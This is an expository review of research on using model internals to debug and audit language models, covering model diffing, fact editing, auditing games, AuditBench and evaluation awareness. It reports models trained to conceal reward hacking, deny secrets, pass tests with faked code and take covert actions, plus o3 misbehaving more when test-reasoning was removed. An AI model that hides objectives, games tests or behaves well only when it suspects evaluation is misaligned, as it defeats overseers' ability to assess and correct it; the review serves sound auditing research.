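Often an engineer knows only that a fault appeared after an update. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested whether activations can reveal what a model learned from fine-tuning. They used 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, most of them fine-tuned on a single narrow subject, such as false facts about baking or risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They converted these differences into words and also used them to steer the models' output. One model had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning only on lists of numbers, and the words obtained from its activation differences included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

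An agent based on GPT-5 received these results and could also send five prompts to both versions. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. The best agent without access to internals could send 50 prompts and did so in 39% of cases. The two agents identified specific details in 30% and 1% of cases, respectively.

These are the largest gains from using internals in any of the debugging studies here, but the conditions were unusually favourable. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text during fine-tuning, the agents could no longer reliably name even the broad subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues conclude that the traces seem specific to narrow fine-tuning and warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistic test cases. The study also only identifies what a model was trained on, such as bad financial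 advice, and doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

The black-box agent may have done badly partly because it had only 50 prompts. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models on 1,000 prompts from real users. Its simple method uses a language model to list the differences between two responses to the same prompt, then groups the recurring differences and summarises each group. This was about as accurate on new prompts as a method based on a sparse autoencoder. Both methods detected harmful advice from a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial tips, although the behaviour appeared in only 3.4% of cases. At that rate, 1,000 ordinary prompts would yield about 34 examples and 50 would yield about two, though an agent that chooses its prompts well can find more.

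The result shows that a language model can describe differences in text about as well as an autoencoder can. It is not evidence against looking inside models, because neither method had access to the internals of the models under comparison. The autoencoder was part of a third model that read their responses. For many updates, descriptions of the text may be enough. For example, both methods detected that a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, and a direct count found them in 13.9% of its responses, up from 0.7%.

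Neither method detected the fault in a Gemma model that researchers had trained to assume its user was female. Both instead detected side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. On these prompts, the model never expressed its assumption, so neither method could find it in the text. Kempf and colleagues think access to the internals could plausibly have revealed it. Reading activations adds the most for faults like this, which affect what a model represents long before they affect what it writes.

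### Failures found in ordinary use

Engineers often have to explain a model's odd answer without an earlier version of the model to compare. Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system called CHIVE to explain such answers. It collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real users. A language model picks out unexpected behaviour, and an agent then edits the prompt in various ways and measures how often the behaviour recurs. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation. Karvonen and colleagues also found that three tools for reading activations did not help predict the effects of prompt edits.

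In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 or made an equivalent mistake in 26 of 30 responses. The parameter names caused the error, which appeared in 1 of 30 responses when the agent renamed them "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic unchanged.

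Such an investigation typically costs a dollar or two. This one traced the mistake to the prompt, which gives the user a workaround. Gemma's weights are unchanged, so it could make the same mistake with the next script that uses these names.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the tools by turning the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They kept only claims where the measured change was at least 50 points or at most 15, so that the right answer would rarely depend on chance. Claude Opus 4.8 then estimated how likely each claim was to be true, either from the transcript alone or with up to five calls to a tool. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, they scored how well Claude ranked true claims above false ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Access to a tool changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending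 on the tool and its settings. Using GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro to make the predictions didn't help either. Inexperience with the tools is an unlikely explanation, since the researchers include developers of two of the three.

The study excluded tools that intervene on the model, because each correct answer was itself found by intervening. A predictor that could edit the prompt would be running the experiment, and one that could steer or patch activations might come close to doing so. The results therefore don't cover steering, activation patching, or methods that trace circuits or examine weights directly. Nobody knows the best possible score either, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

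The test was also limited to failures whose causes someone could isolate by editing a prompt, without examining the model's internals. Developers have more use for such tools when no clean edit exists, as when they want to know whether a model's unstated suspicion that it was being tested affected its answer. Karvonen and colleagues count their result as negative evidence for those cases too. That seems right, though the evidence is indirect. If a tool adds nothing when developers can check its output, they have little reason to trust it when they can't.

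They also suggest why similar tools do well on models with planted flaws. Narrow fine-tuning often leaves a concept in the activations that is unrelated to the conversation, such as cats in a discussion of physics, and an auditor can look for it. The cause of a natural failure is usually already in the prompt. A tool can show that Gemma is representing "max" and a numerical range, but it would show this whether or not the name had caused the mistake.

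Supporters often say these tools are for suggesting hypotheses, which engineers then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four cases from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work on natural-language autoencoders, which Karvonen's group calls one of the few public examples of such debugging. In one case, a model answered an English prompt in Russian. The autoencoder pointed to faulty fine-tuning data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language.

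Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models whose training predated the paper. For every case, both models included the reported cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An engineer still has to narrow down the guesses, and a tool that favours the right one saves work. But for these cases, thinking of the explanation didn't require access to the internals. An engineer would look at the training data to confirm the explanation about Russian.

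### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Weight editing is the repair method that depends most directly on a model's internals. In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that changes a single fact by adjusting the weights of one layer. They chose the layer using causal tracing, a form of activation patching meant to find the activations that carry the fact.

Take the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". In an example from Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers that to 0.001. The researcher then patches in activations from the clean run, a few layers at a time, to see how far the probability recovers. If restoring some layers brought it back to 0.4, the tracing effect there would be

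$$\frac{0.4 - 0.001}{0.923 - 0.001} \approx 0.43.$$

Hase and colleagues found that the tracing effect was a poor guide to where to edit a fact in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. They edited each of 652 facts at nine different layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised that only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits in this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to change.

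The 94.7% is easy to misread because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation must therefore come from failures at that layer, which left little for tracing to explain. If anything, this strengthens the practical conclusion that an engineer can overwrite a fact almost anywhere in the network, including places where tracing finds little sign of it. This probably works because every layer adds to the residual stream, so an edited layer can contribute a new answer that outweighs the old one without removing it.

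After an edit succeeds on the original prompt, researchers also check whether the change carries over to paraphrases and leaves similar facts unchanged. If they edit a model to place Paris in another country, it should still place Marseille in France.

Tracing results did predict editing success to some extent when Hase and colleagues made the editing task more like tracing, with edits that made the model more likely to give the correct answer to a noisy prompt. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing. Current practice partly reflects this, since according to *EngramEdit* (2026), tracing either identifies the layer to edit or just motivates a fixed choice.

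Some later researchers think causal tracing was too coarse. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons and reports better edits than methods based on causal tracing. *SCAN* (2026) traces circuits and reports near-perfect scores after 1,000 successive edits. These comparisons don't by themselves show that better localisation produced the gain, because the methods may also differ in how they change the weights.

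Location is a better guide in a network designed to store facts at identifiable sites. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes a model with a separate, addressable memory. For each fact, a single memory site carried 93–98% of the weight, and tampering with other sites left recall intact. The model could also use the same site when a two-step question required the fact. An engineer needs this reuse for a correction to reach the model's later reasoning, but ordinary transformers aren't guaranteed to store or reuse facts this way.

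Most of this research concerns simple facts, because they have a clear subject and right answer. *Localized Adaptation Reveals Distinct Learning Signatures in Transformers* (2026) points out that other kinds of learning may not follow the same pattern. An engineer who wants to remove a toxic persona has no single sentence to correct, so experiments on facts such as the location of the Space Needle do little to help her decide which weights to change.

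## Safety assessment: finding planted hidden behaviour

An engineer debugging a model starts from a fault somebody has noticed, but a safety assessor may have no reported fault to start from. She has to work out whether the model has any dangerous behaviour at all, and if she finds nothing, she can't tell whether the model has no flaws or she missed one. Nobody can score her work either, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's flaws.

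To test methods for finding hidden behaviour, researchers train an ordinary model to have a particular flaw, and usually to deny it as well. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study to learn about other species. In an auditing game, investigators who don't know what the flaw is try to find it, and the people who planted it check their answers. Researchers can then measure a tool's uplift, which is how much better the same kind of investigator does with it than without it.

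Investigators are scored only on whether they find the planted flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the original model may have had quirks of its own, so an investigator can correctly report one of those and still be marked wrong.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Much later work builds on a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by any method that works, including ones its trainers would object to. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* that the project took several months and required new techniques.

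Four teams then looked for the objective. According to VentureBeat, three of them received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed. It is tempting to credit the weights, but the game tried only two of the four possible combinations of access:

| | With sample training data | Without training data |
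|---|---|---|
| With weights | 3 of 3 teams succeeded | not tried |
| Without weights | not tried | 0 of 1 team succeeded |

Training data counts as outside-the-box access. If the sample contained text that described or demonstrated the objective, a team could have found it with a text search, without examining the weights. To separate the contribution of the weights from that of the data, the organisers would have needed one team with only the weights and another with only the data, and preferably several of each.

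Four teams is also a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it would be the team without the weights. The result is therefore only weak evidence that questioning a model isn't enough.

Games with human teams are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't play again. For this reason, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, could not estimate detection rates from their game, which had only one investigating team. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, replaced the human teams with AI agents and used the model from the four-team game as one of three tests. Researchers can repeat the same game with an agent because it can start each run with no memory of the last.

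### Secrets that a model denies knowing

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) compared tools that read a model's internals with tools that only question it, giving neither kind of tool any training data. They trained three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows instructions written in its prompt in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The third gives advice that suits a woman, or in another version a man, but claims not to know the user's gender.

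The investigator was a smaller language model. It received one exchange with the secret-keeping model and the output of one tool, and had to guess the secret.

The best methods worked by manipulating the conversation. In prefilling, a researcher writes the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. A related trick, which came out of the four-team game, has the model write the *user's* next message. A model may have learned to keep its secret only when it writes as the assistant, and may reveal it when it writes as someone else. With these methods, the investigator succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and Base64 models, even with prompts that asked for the secret outright. (On gender, guessing would be right half the time.)

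Cywiński and colleagues class both methods as black-box because they use only the model's text input and output. But an ordinary chat window doesn't allow either method, so whether an assessor with "black-box access" can use them depends on the interface the developer provides.

The logit lens and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also helped, though less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so the secret is often absent from the activations while it refuses. On ordinary requests, where the models had to act on what they knew, readings from these tools improved the investigator's guesses in most settings. Readings from the original models didn't help, except with Base64, some of which the original model could already decode. So the tools were detecting real traces of the secret, but an assessor would have to choose prompts that make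 the model use it.

Nearly every method failed with the secret-word model when the questions were direct. Its training had strongly suppressed the English word, and prefilling worked noticeably better when the researchers also asked for the word in another language. They caution that a person or a more capable model might have found many of these secrets in a longer conversation.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

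Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on a wider range of flaws. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and presenting code that only passes the given tests as a complete solution. They planted each behaviour in Llama 3.3 70B in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations of a fictional model, PRISM-4, that behaved this way. The researchers then told each model that it was PRISM-4.

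Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further to stop them confessing. An automated system elicited confessions from a model, and another model rewrote the answers to remove the revealing parts. One method, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trained the target model to imitate the rewritten answers. The other, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also penalised the original confessions and produced models that confessed less. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession gave 56 models.

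The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned the target and then made ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

| Added to ordinary chat | Runs that identified the behaviour |
|---|---|
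| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Text completion means giving the model raw text to continue, with no chat format. In a scaffolded method, a second language model writes many varied inputs, runs the target on all of them and returns the results. Without scaffolding, the three methods added nothing to ordinary chat, so the gain depended on using them widely and systematically.

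Results for the white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the flaw into the model. The next table shows averages over five tools: two kinds of steering, SAEs, the logit lens and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations).

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | from 40.2% to 46.9% |
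| Conversations | SFT | less than one point |
| Documents | KTO | down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | down 3.8 points |

The white-box tools did best on the models in the first row, but scaffolded text completion, a black-box tool, did far better on those models, succeeding in 86.6% of runs.

That comparison isn't quite even, because the SAEs, logit lens and oracles read activations from 50 fixed, general-purpose prompts, while the agent could give the scaffolded tools a hint about which topic to explore. A habit that appears only in special circumstances may leave little trace in activations from general prompts. For example, one model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. None of the white-box tools helped the agent discover this, but scaffolded sampling of user messages revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and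 14 of 16 on another, because the models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. In effect, the tool used queries to recover something like the training data, which the losing team in the four-team game lacked.

The hardest targets were the ones trained on conversations and then with KTO, where the agent succeeded in only 22.2% of runs across all tools. Nine of the twelve tools lowered its success rate, and the best raised it by 2.1 percentage points.

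When an audit catches so few flaws, finding nothing is only weak evidence that a model has none. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw of this kind, and her audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit catches 22% of such flaws, finding nothing lowers her estimate only to about 8%. If it catches 87%, her estimate falls to about 1.5%. With a real model, she doesn't know which rate applies.

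AuditBench does not measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a planted behaviour. An agent can count as successful with one correct guess out of ten, even though the other nine may be false alarms.

### When the evidence is there but the agent misses it

One AuditBench model gives answers sceptical of regulation when a user brings up specific AI legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's active features concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. They led the agent to ask about AI policy until it noticed that the model's answers opposed regulation of AI in particular.

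With 56 models and 12 tools, a few improvements of this size would appear by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the agent used the features. But the agent could also find the flaw without the SAE. Activation oracles raised the count to 14 of 16, and two scaffolded black-box tools raised it to 15.

In other cases, a tool produced relevant evidence but the agent still failed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. For the model that wrote code only to pass the tests, the SAE returned a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and didn't check for faked solutions. It is much harder to think of the flaw from the feature than to see that the feature is relevant when you already know the flaw.

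Agents also misread plain text. Petri's summaries of one model described its growing enthusiasm during a conversation, which was the planted behaviour, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

Some tools also distracted the agents. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Steering towards honesty often made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agents wasted time on these. Agents also left some tools unused. In two-thirds of the runs where they could use plain text completion, they never tried it.

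These results measure a tool's performance when used by one fairly small model. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve. But a better agent would also ask better questions, so it might gain as much from black-box tools as from white-box ones.

### When the model's own explanation is true, false or missing

AuditBench doesn't control for the elicitation confounder, in which a tool gets credit for what questioning the model would have revealed. Zhong and colleagues designed their Pando experiments to control for it. They trained 720 small models, each with 2 billion weights, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, a model receives ten facts about a request and its circumstances and decides whether to violate a safety policy. Its rule might be to answer yes only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.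 Each rule used one to four of the ten facts.

A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third learned to give a false explanation citing facts that played no part in the rule, and the rest had no training in explanation. An investigator based on GPT-5.1 saw ten decisions by a model, sometimes with the output of one tool, and wrote down the rule it inferred. A second model applied that rule to the other 90 cases. The table gives the share of those cases it predicted correctly.

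| Added to the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

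Relevance patching refines gradient attribution. Both methods scored higher than the ten decisions alone in every column, usually by three to five points. When the models were truthful, however, asking for an explanation worked better than either method, so they added to questioning only when the explanation was missing or false.

An assessor usually doesn't know which of the three columns describes her case. Relevance patching scored about 79% in all three, while the model's own explanation scored from 73% to 82%. This consistency is a good reason to want access to gradients, even for an assessor who would ask the model first.

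Zhong and colleagues also investigated why the other tools failed. In the car-buying scenario, they had each tool score facts such as the car's colour by how strongly each one appeared inside the model, then checked what the scores depended on. With the logit lens, which fact was being scored explained 47% of the variation, and whether that fact was part of the rule explained only 2%. With relevance patching, the figures were 3% and 56%. The logit lens mostly showed that the model had read the colour, which it would do whether or not colour affected its decision. Gradients measure how the decision would change, so they come closer to showing what the model uses.

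Even a useful signal improved predictions only modestly. When no explanation was available, relevance patching raised the score for naming the right facts, which penalises both omissions and wrong guesses, from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100. Prediction accuracy rose by less than five points, because the investigator still had to work out thresholds from ten examples, such as whether the cut-off for risk was 60 or 70. On the most complex rules, every method scored between 57% and 61%. Zhong and colleagues then had a coding agent try to improve the investigator. After 78 experiments and about $600 of computing, the investigator had gained one or two points over relevance patching.

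A simple program did nearly as well as relevance patching without looking inside the models. It assumed that the rule was a decision tree and took a vote among the trees that fitted the ten decisions. On models with false explanations, it scored 78.5% and relevance patching scored 78.7%, so knowing the rule's form helped about as much as having access to the gradients.

### An audit that used only predictions

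The same thing happened with models that estimate medical risk. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made three flawed copies of each. Some copies predicted too little risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times. It could write and run code, but the code could only request predictions.

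Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on the model with the smallest reversed effect. A script the researchers wrote specifically for these kinds of flaw found all 24.

Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of the two clean neural networks, but these had no planted flaw, so the study didn't test whether weights help find one. They compared how well Astra could write a simpler formula that reproduced each network's predictions. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in those predictions when Astra had the weights and 94.7% when it could only query the networks, so queries were enough to describe these networks.

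Their companion study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), includes such a test on a very small network (209 weights) trained on simulated patients. The training records left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, so the network underestimated their risk. Astra, which could run code, found the bias in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. On an unbiased network, it raised one false alarm in three runs with the weights and none without them. Six successes in six runs on such a small network can show that weight access was unnecessary for finding this flaw, but they can't show whether access helps or hurts slightly.

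Astra's ability to run code mattered more. With the weights in its prompt and no tools, it could recover planted relationships from networks of 353 weights, but its results became unreliable at 3,457. With a calculation tool, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights. Access to the weights made no measurable difference to these results.

Clinical models of this kind are unusually easy to test. Those in the stroke study have only 25 inputs, and an auditor can change one at a time and see the exact numerical output. The rarest planted flaw, a reversed effect of unconsciousness, changed the predictions for only about 1% of patients. By the formula given earlier for random tests, a random sample of about 300 patients would still have a 95% chance of including at least one affected patient. A secret trigger phrase in a language model would be far harder to find this way.

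The stroke study is more informative than most about false alarms because it includes clean models. Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on them. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check across all the models, 60% failed a test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, though 15% of the checkable reports matched nothing the researchers could find in the model.

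When Astra found the planted flaw, it almost always listed it first. But it also produced lists for clean models, and the first item on those lists passed the check in only 6 of 21 cases. An assessor who didn't know which models had planted flaws therefore couldn't simply trust the first item. Liu and Yang recommend having a program test every report with further queries before a person reads it.

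### How closely planted flaws resemble real ones

The main objection to all these experiments is that a planted flaw may be much easier or harder to find than one that arises by itself, and both problems have occurred.

Minder and colleagues compared activations before and after fine-tuning and found that a short course of training on one narrow subject can leave obvious traces. Such traces made white-box tools look unrealistically good on an early version of Cywiński and colleagues' secret-word model. They fixed the problem by mixing in ten times as much unrelated chat. Artificial training can also make black-box tools look better than they are. In AuditBench, giving a model raw text to continue worked best on models whose training consisted of documents, and it might work much less well on a flaw that arose in another way.

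Other organisms may be harder to read than a natural model, because their makers often train them to deny the flaw and the training can also damage them. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that an organism's interpretability depends strongly on its training. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) looked for a reason by comparing organisms with the original models on general knowledge, chat quality and how natural their reasoning and activations were.

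Wang, Bau and Wallace began with 80 of the Pando models that had no training in explanation. These models scored about 14% lower than the original model on chat quality, and their written reasoning was easy to tell apart from the original's. They were retrained to follow the same rules with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one answer over another rather than just imitate one. This restored much of what they had lost. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Among 19 of the models from the *Lottery* study, it also worked better on those that had kept more of the original's general knowledge. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the logit lens's poor results in Pando, but these correlations don't prove it.

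Their remedy is to blend the trained weights with the original ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}.$$

If a weight is 0.6 in the original and 0.7 after training, $q = 0.8$ sets it to 0.68. In one organism with a bias about patients' age, this setting kept the bias about as frequent as before and brought the model closer to the original on medical accuracy and natural reasoning. At $q = 0.6$ or lower, the bias became too weak to count as successfully planted.

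Planted biases weren't always easier to detect in more realistic model organisms. Wang, Bau and Wallace planted biases about patients' race, gender and age in versions of Llama 3.1 8B and audited 163 of them. The Jacobian lens revealed more of the bias in race-biased models with better medical accuracy, but less in gender-biased models with better chat quality. An auditor with only black-box access did best on models whose chain of thought openly used the bias. White-box tools helped with the race-biased models, but steering towards honesty worsened audits of the age-biased models.

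Researchers haven't agreed on how to build a realistic model organism. Wang, Bau and Wallace advise against mixing general chat data into the training set unless it is needed for another reason, because its style showed up in their models' reasoning. Cywiński and colleagues, however, used this kind of mixing to remove traces from activations.

The success rates in these studies therefore can't be carried over to a real model, and neither can a ranking of tools based on one way of training. The evidence that access to internals isn't strictly necessary is less affected, because an investigator who finds a planted flaw through queries didn't need that access to find it, however artificial the flaw was. Artificial training also can't explain all the disappointing results with white-box tools, since three tools for reading activations added nothing on the naturally occurring failures in the CHIVE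 study.

A fairer test would use flaws that arose in ordinary training and that researchers later confirmed. One candidate is the fault Xiao and Aranguri traced in OLMo 2, where harmless formatting requests made the model comply with harmful requests. Separate groups of investigators who had never heard of the fault could search the same model with the weights, the training data, both or neither. This would test the combinations of access that the four-team game left out.

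## Safety assessment: test awareness and concealed abilities

Anyone who raises the right subject can discover a hidden habit such as favouring one country's interests. A model that can tell a test from real use is harder to assess, because it may behave well only during tests. Researchers call this recognition of a test "evaluation awareness". It needn't involve a plan to deceive, since a model may have learned in training that certain kinds of prompt call for extra caution.

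Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate $p_0$ when it takes a situation to be real and at a lower rate $p_1$ when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $a$ of the test cases, the tests will show a rate of

$$(1-a)\,p_0 + a\,p_1,$$

which is too low by $a(p_0 - p_1)$. With rates of 10% and 2%, and a model that recognises half of its tests, the assessor measures 6% when the rate in real use is close to 10%. Running ten times as many tests would only give her a more precise 6%.

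This is the mismatch between testing and use that Srivastava studied, and here the trigger is the absence of any sign of a test. The obvious remedy is to make the tests more realistic, just as an engineer would take a self-driving car out in the snow, but the assessor can't see whether the model believed her scenario the way the engineer can see the snow. To correct her estimate, she needs to know how often the model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when it does. This is currently the strongest case for white-box access, because test awareness makes a model's outputs unreliable evidence.

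### Editing the reasoning

The clearest evidence that test awareness changes behaviour came from text. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) and Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) describe a joint study of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. Apollo Research tests AI models for deception. The study counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task.

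At first, o3 took covert actions in 13% of cases and o4-mini in 8.7%. The researchers then trained both models to read a set of rules against such actions and reason about them before acting. Across 26 evaluations unlike the training tasks, the rates fell to 0.4% and 0.3%. OpenAI warns that such a fall is ambiguous, because a model that has stopped scheming looks the same from outside as one that has learned to hide it better.

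The models had also become more likely to mention in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The share of samples with such a remark rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini. The anti-scheming rules weren't the only possible cause, because Apollo Research also found a rise from 2.0% to 20.6% between early and late versions of a model from an experimental OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve capabilities.

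To test whether these remarks affected o3's behavior, the researchers edited its chain of thought and let it continue from the altered text. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed the reasoning about tests, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such reasoning. The starting rates presumably differ because the researchers could remove remarks only from reasoning that contained them.

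Those figures give a rough estimate of how much spoken awareness distorted the original tests. If recognising a test lowers the rate by 11 points, and o3 mentioned tests in 2.3% of samples, the measured rate was too low by only about a quarter of a point. At 20.6%, the error would exceed two points. Spoken awareness also can't explain most of the improvement after training. Even if o3 behaved well in all of the 4.5% of samples only because it recognised the test, that would account for at most 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall. The rest must come from real improvement, unspoken awareness, or both.

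The improvement may have been smaller in ordinary use. On conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic, the same training cut deception from 31.4% to 14.2%, a much smaller reduction than the thirtyfold one on the scheming tests. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why, but says test awareness may be a factor. It also measured deception differently on these conversations, so the two reductions aren't directly comparable.

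This work did not require access to o3's weights. OpenAI gave Apollo Research rate-limited access to the full reasoning text, and the experiment also required a way to edit that text and have the model continue from the edited version. The method resembles prefilling, and a developer could offer it without exposing any activations.

With this method, a researcher can only delete a suspicion that the model has written down. The model's written reasoning can also be hard to interpret. Apollo Research reports reasoning that ran for many pages without a clear conclusion, and cases where o3 guessed the purpose of a test correctly and misbehaved anyway.

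### Suspicion that a model doesn't state

According to Apollo Research, by May 2026 the system cards (safety reports developers publish with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark all described models that openly wondered whether they were being tested. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, a model offered only to selected partners, Anthropic also checked whether the model suspected a test without saying so.

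An automated auditor put Mythos Preview through invented scenarios, and the researchers discarded transcripts in which the scenario mentioned evaluation or monitoring. They read the model's activations just before each reply, using the part of a natural-language autoencoder that describes activations in words. Another model judged whether each description referred to a test. Of the model's turns, 83.0% showed no sign of test awareness, 9.4% were unclear and 7.6% showed awareness in some form.

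Apollo Research reports unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of turns and spoken awareness in 0.8%, so someone who read only the model's text would have noticed about one aware turn in nine. The share is higher when counted by conversation, because a long conversation has many turns in which a suspicion can arise. Anthropic found that 28.7% of conversations contained at least one turn with unspoken awareness.

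In one scenario, Mythos Preview played the shopping assistant of a fictional darknet market, and a user tried to buy highly enriched uranium. The model refused, and its written reasoning was about nuclear proliferation, but the descriptions of its activations included "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". An assessor who saw only the text would count this as a principled refusal. That may well be correct, because recognising a test doesn't show that the model would have acted differently outside a test.

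In May 2026, Anthropic reported higher rates on other tests. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, such as deleting important files, the autoencoder's descriptions showed signs of test awareness 16% of the time, though Claude never mentioned a test. The 16% applies only to that evaluation. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, the descriptions indicated awareness on 26% of problems. A high rate there is less worrying because the benchmark measures skill and isn't designed to elicit misbehavior.

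The accuracy of these rates depends on the accuracy of the descriptions, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge they can't check against the truth because nobody can observe what a model believes. Instead, they checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. The descriptions mentioned tests more often on evaluation transcripts than on real traffic, and less often after the researchers rewrote a test to be more realistic. In real conversations that Claude users had agreed to share, the rate was below 1%. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic found unspoken awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns of real coding work, or roughly 0.3%.

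These comparisons rule out a tool that reports tests everywhere, but not one that makes a subtler mistake. The model that writes the descriptions began as a copy of the model under study. If an activation encodes a planned shutdown and an engineer's embarrassing secret, the describing model might add that the scenario sounds like a test, even if the original model had not inferred this. A tool with this flaw would also report fewer tests in realistic scenarios and almost none in everyday coding. Anthropic concedes that real work with higher stakes might produce more false readings than its coding transcripts did.

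A second tool, a probe, gave only partial support. The researchers built it from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without a statement that it was a test. They found the probe somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the written descriptions. They published four examples in which both tools gave a strong signal, including the uranium case.

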